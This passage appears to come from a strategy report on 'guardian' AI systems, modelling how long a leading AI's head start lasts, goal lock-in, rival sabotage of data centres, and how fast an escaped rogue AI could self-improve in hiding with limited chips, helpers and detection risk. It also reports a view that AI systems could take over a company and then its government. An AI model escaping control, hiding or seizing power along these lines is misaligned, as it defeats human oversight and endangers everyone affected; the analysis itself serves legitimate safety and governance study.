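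The Los Alamos researchers would prepare a wide variety of options, so that one breakthrough could not defeat them all, and would innovate constantly. They acknowledge that this could start an arms race. Variety gives a guardian some protection after it stops improving, because a rival would have to overcome several unrelated defences. Constant innovation amounts to keeping a permanent lead, or at least keeping up with rivals.

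### Institutions and goals that persist

A guardian might also try to make its own purpose permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI with human-level general ability would make it possible to preserve detailed goals almost perfectly and to run institutions that pursued them for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. Human institutions change because their members die and their successors understand the founders' intentions differently. An AI system doesn't have to age, and its makers can store exact copies of it.

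Error correction keeps copies of a guardian's goals exact. Suppose the goals are stored as a long string of ones and zeros in nine places, and between checks each copy has a 1% chance of an error at any given position. At each check, the system takes a majority vote at every position and corrects any copy that disagrees. The vote is wrong at a given position only if at least five copies have an error there, and the chance of that is about one in 80 million. With three copies, it would be about one in 3,400. Adding copies quickly makes wrong votes rarer, and repairing the copies at each check keeps small errors from building up.

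Stored goals do not settle every new case, so an institution also needs a way to interpret them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that it could consult preserved minds, such as AI systems or detailed simulations of particular people's brains, and restore them to their original state when necessary. The institution could then ask the same adviser the same question a thousand years later.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but an attacker who broke into five of the nine storage sites could deliberately alter the goals, and the vote would then change the other four to match. A mistake in the vote-counting software could affect all nine at once. Interpreting the goals is harder still, because an adviser restored to its state in 2040 might not understand the world of 2400 well enough to apply them. If it learned about that world first, its judgement might drift, which restoring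 it was supposed to prevent.

A more basic limit is that preserving a goal doesn't defeat a rival. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make their strongest claim about an institution whose position is already secure, because most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to establish it and have given it the means to defend itself. A guardian with perfectly preserved goals could still lose to a newer system with more computing power, and its predictability might even help its opponent. Lock-in could still be valuable for keeping people from relaxing a chip limit through carelessness or a change of government, but it would preserve a mistaken limit just as firmly.

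The table sets out how each measure wears away and what a guardian would have to do to renew it.

| Measure | What wears it out | How fast | What renewal demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Smuggling, stockpiles, new factories | Slowly while a few factories make nearly all advanced chips | Diligence |
| Limit on computation for training | Better methods and data, training spread over many sites | About 2 to 10 years for a thousandfold margin | Diligence to tighten it, and research close to rivals' to know how far |
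| International agreement that also bans research | Secret projects, loss of trust, AI that does research | Suddenly, if AI takes over research | Inspections and political will, and greater ability if AI does the research |
| Repaired software | New code, and models that find new kinds of flaw | Potentially with each new generation of models | A search as capable as the attacker's, with time to install repairs |
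| Physical defences | Attacks by other routes, new technology | Formerly decades, now hard to predict | Maintenance, and new designs when attackers find another route |
| Preserved goals and institutions | Shared errors, changing interpretation, stronger rivals | Perhaps very slowly, if nothing stronger opposes them | Copying and checking, with other measures to hold rivals back |

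## How long a head start would be needed, and would it last?

A guardian AI could cap its rivals' abilities only if it was strong enough to make them accept the cap, and it would need time to find their chips and set up inspections. How long a head start it would need depends on how fast AI is improving. A few months might be plenty in a fast takeoff, while a few years might achieve little in a slow one. But a lead is harder to keep when AI is improving quickly, and rivals who see it growing may attack before the guardian can use it.

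### Why a fast takeoff favours the leader

Bostrom argues that the leading project will probably gain a decisive strategic advantage if takeoff is fast. According to Grace's summary, the leaders in his historical examples were a few months to a few years ahead. A takeoff lasting a few weeks would therefore probably end before the next project's began. If takeoff lasted ten years, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

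A follower that starts before the leader has finished improving might still be far behind. Suppose an AI's ability doubles after six months, then after three more months, then after another six weeks, and so on. After ten doublings, which take just under a year, it is 1,024 times as able as when it began. A follower that improves on the same schedule but started one month later is then only about 12 times as able as when it began. The leader is about 86 times as able as the follower, but has only about a month to use this advantage before the follower reaches the same level.

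Christiano thinks this overrates what a small group can do with better technology. Such a group usually sells or leases the technology, because it is more useful when more people have it, so it spreads around the world. Even in wartime, when sharing might help an enemy, he expects allies to pool their technology until only a handful of factions remain. The 10,000-fold increase in productivity he considers would raise a billion-dollar project's output to $10 trillion, which he notes is a modest fraction of the world's. A 1,000-fold increase would leave the project smaller than the world's armed forces.

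Budgets have grown since he made this estimate in 2014. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that investment in AI training had doubled every year for nearly a decade. A project with $100 billion would need only a 100-fold increase to reach the same output. But this assumes that no one else makes progress. Grace points out that until an AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, which is probably improving about as fast.

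A member of Grace's reading group replied that a project would not have to outproduce the world. It might need to control only one well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or it could steal what others produced. Christiano answered that AI seems better suited to productive work than to war, which also takes soldiers and equipment. He thought governments were more likely to seize a rich company's property than the company was to steal the world's. He allowed that the value of different resources might change suddenly. If AI research became the most important activity in the world, a company's share of the world's resources could jump from 0.01% to 90%.

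### How much of a lead would be enough?

Before working on AI 2040, Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one project could gain a decisive lead even without a sudden takeoff. If the future were like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, as Christiano had forecast, Kokotajlo saw at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would be able to take over the world. A project whose AI was safe might choose not to, and might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects, which is close to what a guardian would do.

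Kokotajlo estimated the lead needed from military history. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, he imagined the Germany of 1939 attacking the world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane could shoot down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was.

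Kokotajlo says he is not a historian. The comparison also favours the leader, because Germany in 1939 already had factories, trained soldiers and thousands of weapons. An AI project with designs 30 years ahead of everyone else's would still have to build the weapons, and its rivals would notice.

He then had to explain how one project could get so far ahead. In his model, each project discovers ideas and decides whether to publish them or keep them secret. It can use its own secret ideas and everything published. The project with the most secret ideas is therefore ahead of every rival, even though the rivals together discover more than it does.

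The leader would have to keep its secrets, which England failed to do during the Industrial Revolution. England passed laws to keep its new technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs took blueprints and skills abroad. Kokotajlo thought one AI company would leak much less than a whole economy and would have to keep its secrets for only a few years. He also expected spying to speed up far less than research, since people and institutions would be much the same as before. The company also wouldn't have to sell its discoveries to survive. DeepMind, for example, was losing about a billion dollars a year at the time, and its parent company covered the losses.

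In his example, the leader starts a year ahead and leaks cut this to six months. He says that six months would by then equal 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years. It would reach the 30-year mark only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

### Why a lead shrinks as everyone speeds up

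Kokotajlo later withdrew a key step of this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in clock time. If the leader has 300 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 ideas a year, the leader is three years ahead. If everyone moves ten times faster, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas put the leader only 0.3 years ahead.

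He compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating on a ramp to a motorway. If one enters three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is what happens if every project keeps all its ideas secret. If the leader instead discovers only 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public research, it is as if a strong wind, blowing equally on both cars, provided 90% of the acceleration. The distance then grows slightly, while the gap in time shrinks dramatically.

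A formula can show how much it shrinks. Let s be the share of its new ideas that each project discovers itself, and suppose that these discoveries grow in proportion to the ideas it already has. If everyone's progress becomes S times as fast, the lead in ideas grows by a factor of S^s, and

new lead in time = old lead in time × S^s / S

The table starts with a lead of three years, or 36 months.

| Share of new ideas each project discovers itself | Lead when progress is 10 times faster | Lead when progress is 100 times faster |
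|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | 0.4 months |
| 10% | 4.5 months | 0.6 months |
| 30% | 7.2 months | 1.4 months |
| 50% | 11.4 months | 3.6 months |
| All | 36 months | 36 months |
| Lead needed, by Kokotajlo's estimate | 36 months | 3.6 months |

If projects share nothing, the three-year lead becomes decisive once progress is ten times faster. If they make half their discoveries themselves, progress has to be 100 times faster. If they make only 30% themselves, it has to be more than 2,000 times faster, and if they make 10%, ten billion times faster.

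Kokotajlo is more optimistic about the leader's chances. He thinks a company that did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. The formula is less favorable to the leader, partly because it assumes that the follower discovers as large a share of its own ideas as the leader does. A company that did 30% of the world's research and had much smaller rivals would pull away faster than the table suggests.

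A reader asked whether power might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo's figures fit this better than he seems to have noticed. Thirty years at 100 ideas a year and three years at 1,000 a year both come to 3,000 ideas. His estimate therefore implies that a project needs a lead of about 3,000 ideas, however fast everyone is moving. A leader with 300 secret ideas has a tenth of that, and a general speed-up helps only if it adds to the leader's secret ideas.

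The length of a guardian's lead in calendar time also matters, because some of its work cannot be hurried much. Installing software patches and developing chip monitoring, for example, can take many months. If the lead shrank from three years to four and a half months, the guardian might not finish this work in time, even if it was further ahead in ideas than ever. AI could speed up some of the work, but not the parts that depend on other people's consent.

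Kokotajlo still thinks a decisive lead is probably more likely now than in the past, because spying and leaking may not speed up as much as research does. He also doubts that a company would have to fight a government, since it could use AI to lobby and campaign until it controlled the government. He usually imagines that AI systems have already taken over the company by then.

### Can a short lead be made to last?

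In *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be decisive, and that "mere months" might be enough in a very fast takeoff. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a short lead would have the same effect as the coalition's lead of decades.

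The Gulf War shows that a technological lead can win battles against a large army, but it is a poor guide to lasting control. The coalition defeated only Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, and left its government in power. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could find and disable an enemy's nuclear forces before they were used, for example with tiny drones, but nobody can test this.

His argument also depends on the leader keeping its secrets. In 2024 he thought American laboratories were so badly protected that China could easily steal their methods, or even a finished model. China could then run its own takeoff, perhaps a faster one because it would be less careful.

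Leaders may also have to use part of their lead for safety work. Aschenbrenner suggests that a project might need to pause for six months in the middle of a takeoff to make sure its AI is safe, which a two-month lead would not allow.

Amadori and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that a "temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". The reasoning is that AI that speeds up AI research keeps its owner ahead. In Kokotajlo's terms, it would raise the share of new ideas that the leader discovers itself. But if several companies had such AI, the leader would stay ahead by the same amount of time.

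Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether any single step would be decisive. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent people at every mental task.) They suggest numbering AI systems by level of ability. People who want to race to AGI seem to imagine that at some level, an AI can dominate every weaker one, even one just a level below. But an AI at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 and not one at level 29. The leader could then keep reaching new levels without ever dominating a close follower.

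Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give several reasons a follower is likely to stay close. Catching up may be easier than advancing, because followers can distil the leader's models and each further gain takes the leader more resources. Followers may also be able to steal the leader's models, since people generally put AI companies at two or three on a five-point scale of computer security, where five means withstanding the best-equipped governments. Military strength may also depend mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which take time to manufacture. But they admit that AI could improve training methods fast enough to outpace diminishing returns, in which case the gap might widen quickly.

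They reply that a very fast takeoff makes it more likely that nobody controls the result. This is a good argument against a government racing to rule the world, but it does not show that the AI itself would lack a decisive lead. It is also a reason to be wary of creating a guardian in a very fast takeoff, which would give the guardian the longest lead in ability and its makers the least time to check it.

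### How large are the leads now?

The leads among top AI developers are small. On Epoch AI's capability index, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 when it came out in February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 156.1 in March, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2 in April. These differences are much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so the three companies reached about the same level within two months.

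An Anthropic pitch to investors, which Amadori and colleagues also quote, predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later rounds of model development. By spring 2026 no company had pulled away from the others, though those rounds had only begun.

Followers further back are several months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* compares open-weight models with closed ones on general ability and particular skills. AISI has measured the gap in hacking ability, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released in June 2026. The table gives their figures in months.

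| Comparison | Gap in months | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models behind closed ones in general ability, since January 2026 | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 behind American models in general ability | About 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 behind closed models in hacking | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 behind closed models in hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones in reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 | Epoch AI |
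| Chinese models behind American ones in general ability, since 2023 | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |

The real gaps may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost half. Part of that difference may come from outside companies running the open models badly during the private tests. All these comparisons also cover only models that outsiders can test, so a developer that kept its best model to itself would be further ahead than they suggest.

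These leads fall far short of Kokotajlo's estimate. If progress became ten times faster and projects discovered 10% of their new ideas themselves, a seven-month lead would shrink to about four weeks, but a decisive lead would have to be three years. Even if no ideas leaked and the lead stayed at seven months, it would be decisive only once progress was about 50 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution.

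The gap also depends on what the leader does. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide the abilities of Chinese models into those that China develops itself and those that come from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, spying and other routes. They say people should ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. A follower that depended heavily on the leader would slow down too. So a guardian's makers might be able to pause longer than today's figures suggest, especially if they kept rivals from learning from its answers.

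Governments are already trying to widen the gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. But the leading American companies are only two months apart, and a guardian would have to stay ahead of its nearest rival in any country.

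Followers can turn a leader's defensive work against it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes to the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A guardian that published fixes would reveal the flaws to attackers, who could exploit them until everyone had installed the fixes.

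### Would rivals allow it?

Besides trying to catch up, the follower could attack the leader's project. Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage, which could begin with spying to learn what to target. The follower could then bribe or blackmail someone inside the project to tamper with the model or its training data, or hack the training so that the finished AI performed badly. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the building.

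The leader could bury its data centre, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction. A project with a seven-month lead would lose it during construction. Insiders and hackers could still reach the data centre underground, and a rival could threaten something else that the leader's country valued.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a government trying to reach superintelligence first faces a dilemma. Rivals who can spy on the project can copy its work and keep pace, while rivals who can't may fear it enough to attack. A slow build-up doesn't avoid the problem, because rivals could see who was going to win and would have time to interfere.

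Katzke and Futerman think a project could avoid a serious risk of war in only three situations. Its rivals might not have realised how important superintelligence is, but then there would be no race to win. It might keep its progress secret, but its energy use, supply chains and the movements of its researchers would probably reveal it. Or its rivals might believe they could still win, which would mean its lead was small. The same argument applies to a national guardian, because other countries could not easily tell whether it would stop at policing AI.

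Katzke and Futerman's argument assumes that governments are well informed and care most about their own survival. Real governments may misjudge the danger or hesitate to start a war. Still, Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI races in which trailing countries regularly ended up in military conflict with the leader.

Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win, promising not to interfere in its affairs and to give it a share of the benefits. But if Katzke and Futerman are right, that is also when China would have the most reason to attack. An earlier offer, or a guardian that several countries ran together, would give rivals less to fear but also more access to the guardian.

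Sabotage might only delay rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that researchers can keep finding better methods even if nobody dares to build a huge data centre, and that such centres may eventually be unnecessary. Defences against hacking may also improve until missiles are the only threat left, which would make a mistake much more dangerous. Mutual sabotage could hold every country back for a while, as a guardian's cap would, but it would also hold back any country trying to build the guardian.

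### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States did not turn its four-year nuclear monopoly into lasting control. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bombs, but still needed four more years to make its own. Meanwhile, some people proposed using the advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, suggested preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

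Members of Grace's reading group disagreed about whether the United States could have won such a war. One thought it could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly making more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. It also had strong air defences at a time when planes had to deliver the bombs, and it might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Others doubted that the United States could have kept control even if it had won.

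By Kokotajlo's estimate, the four-year American nuclear monopoly was much too short, because a lead of about 30 years was needed at the pace of the time. The monopoly gave way to mutual deterrence, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences so that neither could safely strike first. The United States also considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but did not do it.

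One part of the American effort to control nuclear weapons did last. Aschenbrenner describes how the United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they agreed not to build weapons, and backed the arrangement with its military power. But the main treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, came long after the American nuclear monopoly had ended, and the Soviet Union helped write it. This suggests that a guardian's makers might get lasting limits by reaching an agreement with their strongest rivals, even after losing their lead, though the agreement would not keep those rivals from having dangerous AI.

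The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is limited, and the differences do not all favour the same side. AI can speed up AI research, whereas a stock of bombs does not help design better ones, so an AI leader might pull further ahead during its head start. A guardian might also be able to disable particular computers without killing anyone, which would make its owners less reluctant to use it than American leaders were to bomb Soviet cities.

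Theft could erode a guardian AI's lead faster than it eroded the American lead in nuclear weapons. Soviet spies passed on bomb designs, but Soviet engineers still had to produce the plutonium and build the bomb. Someone who stole a guardian's files would have a working copy as soon as they found enough chips to run it, so the guardian's lead over that rival could end within days.

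## What happens if the rogue system is improving itself?

A rogue AI that had just escaped would probably have far fewer resources than a guardian AI, and it might be less capable too. But if the rogue was improving itself faster than the guardian was improving, the guardian's lead would shrink. How long the lead lasted would depend on its initial size, how fast each side improved, and whether the rogue could get what it needed to keep improving.

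### How long would the rogue take to catch up?

The simplest case is steady improvement, in which each system's ability doubles in a fixed time. If the guardian starts out L times as able as the rogue, the rogue draws level after

time = ln(L) / (g_rogue − g_guardian)

If both systems improve at constant exponential rates, the time the rogue needs to catch up is the natural logarithm of the guardian's lead divided by the difference between their yearly growth rates. A system that doubles its ability every six months has a growth rate of about 1.39, and one that doubles every nine months has a rate of about 0.92. If the guardian has a tenfold lead and doubles every nine months while the rogue doubles every six, the rogue catches up in 2.30 / 0.46, or about 5 years. If the guardian stops improving, the rogue needs only about 1.7 years.

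These growth rates are assumptions, since nobody has measured how fast a rogue AI would improve, but they are not far from the pace of ordinary AI development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by the evaluation group METR, which show that the length of task AI systems can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with about every seven months before that.

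The table uses the same assumed rates for leads of different sizes.

| Guardian's lead in ability at the start | Catch-up time if the guardian doubles every 9 months | Catch-up time if the guardian stops |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.5 years | 0.5 years |
| 10-fold | 5.0 years | 1.7 years |
| 100-fold | 10.0 years | 3.3 years |
| 1,000-fold | 14.9 years | 5.0 years |

Each tenfold increase in the lead adds another five years, so even an enormous head start runs out fairly soon. Changing the growth rates has a larger effect. If the guardian doubled its ability every seven months instead of nine, a tenfold lead would last almost 12 years. If the rogue took a year to double, it would never catch a guardian that took nine months.

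### What if improvement speeds itself up?

Steady growth may be the wrong assumption, because a more capable AI can do AI research faster. A common way to describe this is

dA/dt = kA^(1+e)

where A is the AI's ability, k sets how fast it improves at a given ability, and e sets whether progress speeds up as ability rises. If e is zero, growth is steady, as in the examples above. If e is positive, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

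Chan and colleagues use data on past AI research to estimate what would happen if AI systems did all the work. Based on their figures, e is 0.39, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, roughly today's pace of software improvement. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start.

An early starter's lead grows on such a curve. Suppose the guardian starts ten times as able as the rogue, both have the same k and e, and the rogue's first doubling takes 4.5 months. With the rogue's starting ability set at 1, the two would develop like this.

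| Months | Guardian's ability | Rogue's ability | Guardian's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10-fold |
| 3 | 35 | 1.6 | 23-fold |
| 6 | 460 | 2.6 | 170-fold |
| 7 | 4,100 | 3.2 | 1,300-fold |

In the equation, the guardian's ability becomes infinite before the end of the eighth month. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this. He treats the equation as describing part of the process, and says it must eventually stop fitting because something will limit growth.

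The rogue in the table reaches each level of ability about 11 months after the guardian does. If both systems eventually reach the same limit, the guardian's lead disappears when the rogue catches up. A head start on this curve therefore becomes permanent only if the guardian uses those months, when its lead in ability would be overwhelming, to disable the rogue or stop its growth.

Ord also argues that such extreme growth is harder to get than recent models suggest, because each round of improvement takes time. For growth to approach infinity at a fixed date, the time per round has to shrink towards zero. Training a leading model can now take three months or more. If nobody could shorten that, a rogue system one round behind would stay about three months behind, though progress could still be very fast because each round might bring a larger gain than the last. Developers can sometimes improve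 a model without retraining it from scratch, which would shorten the rounds.

A rogue can overtake the guardian if its k is high enough. With e at 0.39, it overcomes a tenfold disadvantage only if its k is more than 10^0.39, or about 2.5, times the guardian's. In this model, a rogue with twice the guardian's k never catches up, but one with three times the guardian's k draws level after about 5.6 months. A twofold lead protects the guardian only if the rogue's k is less than 1.3 times the guardian's, and a 10% lead is lost to a rogue whose k is about 4% higher, an advantage that one good discovery might provide.

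Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to countries. It argues that if AI makes economic growth speed itself up, the country that starts with the largest economy will produce an ever larger share of the world's output. But if the other countries trade with one another, the leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow them. Countries that are behind can also copy inventions that the leader worked hard to make, which the essay considers the most serious objection to its argument.

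A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied with Kokotajlo's point that copying speeds up less than research does. That point is weaker when applied to a rogue AI, because it could read and use published research as fast as the guardian could.

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models competition between blocs of countries and finds that an early lead in AI may be lasting or temporary. Once the leader's gains pay for further gains, the model treats falling behind as "essentially permanent". In a post also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the model's author reports that 96% of the runs that ended in lasting dominance involved self-reinforcing AI progress. The median time to reach dominance this way was about ten years, though some runs took only three. These results concern whole economies, which have to build factories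 and find customers, so they are weak evidence of how fast an escaped AI would grow.

### Can better software keep the loop going?

A rogue AI in hiding could not easily build chip factories, so much of its growth would have to come from software, meaning better algorithms, better training data and better ways of using the chips it had. Whether software alone can sustain accelerating progress is one of the main disputes in research on AI takeoff.

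Researchers usually model self-improvement using the returns to research effort, r. If doubling total research effort doubles the efficiency of AI software, r is 1. If r is above 1, AI gets better at finding ideas faster than ideas become harder to find, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, the reverse is true and progress slows.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three ranges extend well below 1. Ho and Whitfill then adjusted for research's need for computing power, to which they attributed about two-thirds of research output. If computing power stays fixed while the number of AI researchers grows, the estimates of r fall to a third of their original values,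 and all of them are below 1.

The difference is large. Every case in the table starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months. The table uses the figures from Chan and colleagues, with and without Ho and Whitfill's correction.

| What happens to progress | Time to become 10 times as able | 100 times as able | 1,000 times as able |
|---|---|---|---|
| It accelerates (e = 0.39) | 11 months | 16 months | 18 months |
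| It stays steady (e = 0) | 15 months | 30 months | 45 months |
| Fixed computing power slows it (e = −0.54) | 25 months | 9 years | 34 years |

Even in the slowest case, the rogue would become ten times as able in about two years, enough to erase a tenfold lead if the guardian had stopped improving. If the guardian had stopped with a thousandfold lead, the rogue would need decades to catch up.

Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence weak and want experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power to see how much this affects their results. They also point out that equations fitted to economies growing by a few percent a year may not describe a workforce that grows by orders of magnitude.

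Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the need for experiments one of the strongest objections to an accelerating loop. Epoch AI leans against such a loop because some new methods help mainly in very large training runs. It still gives about a 15% chance to extremely fast progress, in which software becomes 100,000 times as efficient in a year.

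More recent work suggests that the self-improvement loop is more likely to succeed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress. AI becomes more capable when it can do research tasks it previously could not, and more efficient when it can do the same tasks with less computing power. Tadepalli finds that progress accelerates only if both improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit the pace. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more and more tasks.

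Tadepalli estimates the returns from capability at 3.45 and from efficiency at 1.07. Both must exceed 1 for the self-improvement loop to sustain itself. In the simulations, the loop sustains itself 49% of the time, and efficiency has the lower return 80% of the time. But the model leaves out the computing power that developers need for training and experiments, and including it brought Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1. So 49% is probably too high for a system that cannot obtain more chips.

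A shortage of training data could also slow a rogue down. Forethought considered ways this might stop an accelerating loop and was sceptical that it would. Chan and colleagues think the effect depends on the field, because an AI can quickly test a change to software but may have to wait for laboratory results in biology. A rogue might therefore become extremely good at AI research and hacking long before it was good at making diseases.

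AI companies do not seem to have reached a self-sustaining loop of AI improvement yet. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that such a loop would require a one-point gain in AI capability to make research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. A rogue that escaped next year might therefore do much more of the work of improving itself than one that escaped today.

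### What would a rogue need in order to grow?

Ord's version of the growth equation shows how much computing power matters:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

C is the computing power devoted to research, δ is how productive each AI researcher is, λ is how much adding researchers speeds up progress, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The k in the simpler equation is therefore δC^λ. A rogue with fewer chips follows a curve of the same shape, but moves along it more slowly.

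Chan and colleagues' figures imply a λ of 1.40. If a system with a leading developer's computing power needed 17 months to start improving ten times as fast, a system with half as much would need 3.8 years, and one with a tenth would need about 36 years. These figures may exaggerate the handicap. Economists usually assume that λ is no more than 1, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. If progress were simply proportional to computing power, a rogue with a tenth as much would need about 14 years. The equation also leaves out what the rogue could learn from others. If companies kept publishing better methods, it would improve even if it did no research of its own.

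A small rogue system could still be powerful. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to run the equivalent of about 20 million top researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs. A rogue with a thousandth of that computing power could run 20,000, more than any leading AI company employs now. It could do a great deal of harm with them, but it would be competing against developers with a thousand times as many.

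The rogue system would also have to test its ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of models. A rogue system that used all its chips to run copies of itself would have many researchers but no computing power left for their experiments.

Money limits growth too. AI companies can buy more chips because investors expect large profits. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment pays for most of the companies' spending. Better AI brings in more money, which buys more chips, which help make better AI. A rogue system in hiding would have trouble doing the same, because it could not openly raise billions of dollars or build a data centre.

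People might be another bottleneck. In Tadepalli's model, research requires many tasks that cannot easily replace one another, and people must do the ones that AI cannot. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, unlimited computing power raises a team's output at most about 370-fold. A company with 1,000 human researchers could in principle do the work of 370,000, but a rogue AI with ten human helpers could do the work of only 3,700. With no helpers, it would make no progress until AI could do every task. That assumption is probably too strict, since a rogue AI might do the remaining tasks badly instead of not at all. Still, the model suggests that the danger rises sharply as AI companies automate the last parts of their research.

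All this takes time, during which someone may notice. Suppose the authorities have a 5% chance each month of discovering a rogue that is trying to improve itself. A rogue that needs 17 months has about a 42% chance of finishing unnoticed. If it has half the computing power and needs 45 months, its chance falls to about 10%. Limiting a rogue's resources therefore helps a guardian by slowing the rogue down and giving people longer to find it.

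### Does the guardian have to outgrow it?

People who think a guardian needs a permanent lead expect some rogue to get what it needs sooner or later. The guardian would then have to find the rogue and be strong enough to beat it, and by the catch-up formula, a guardian that had stopped improving would have little time to do so. The guardian would not necessarily need better methods than the rogue. By Ord's equation, with λ at 1.40, a rogue using the same methods would need about 1.9 times the guardian's computing power to overcome a tenfold lead. A guardian backed by governments should be able to keep a rogue from getting that much.

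Christiano has made a similar argument, which he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. If people could build AI systems that reliably served them, those systems could compete for control as effectively as rogue ones, and the outcome would depend mostly on which side had more resources. This assumes that people would let their AI systems fight without much supervision, so it is open to Vermeer's doubt that a hunter/killer AI could both win and stay under human control.

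People who think a head start is enough would have the guardian restrict chips and dangerous research before any rogue existed. A later rogue might then take ten years to double its ability instead of six months, and a guardian that began ten times as capable and stopped improving would stay ahead for about 33 years. It might never have to find the rogue if the rogue stayed too weak to do serious harm.

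Much of this depends on the disputed question of whether software can sustain accelerating improvement on fixed computing power. If progress slows down instead, limits on chips could hold a rogue back for decades, as long as nobody published methods it could use. If software can sustain the acceleration, a rogue below the limit would still speed up eventually, but the early growth could look harmless. With e at 0.39, the equation has ability becoming infinite at a finite date, yet halfway to that date the system is only about six times as able as it was at the start. People who saw such slow growth might conclude that the limit was working and relax it.

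Defences that take a long time to build would have to be ready before a rogue system started improving rapidly. Chan and colleagues think that attackers and defenders could keep pace with each other in mostly digital fields, because AI speeds up both. But even if AI could design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, the virus would spread by itself, while people would have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

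### What if the rogue is already hidden?

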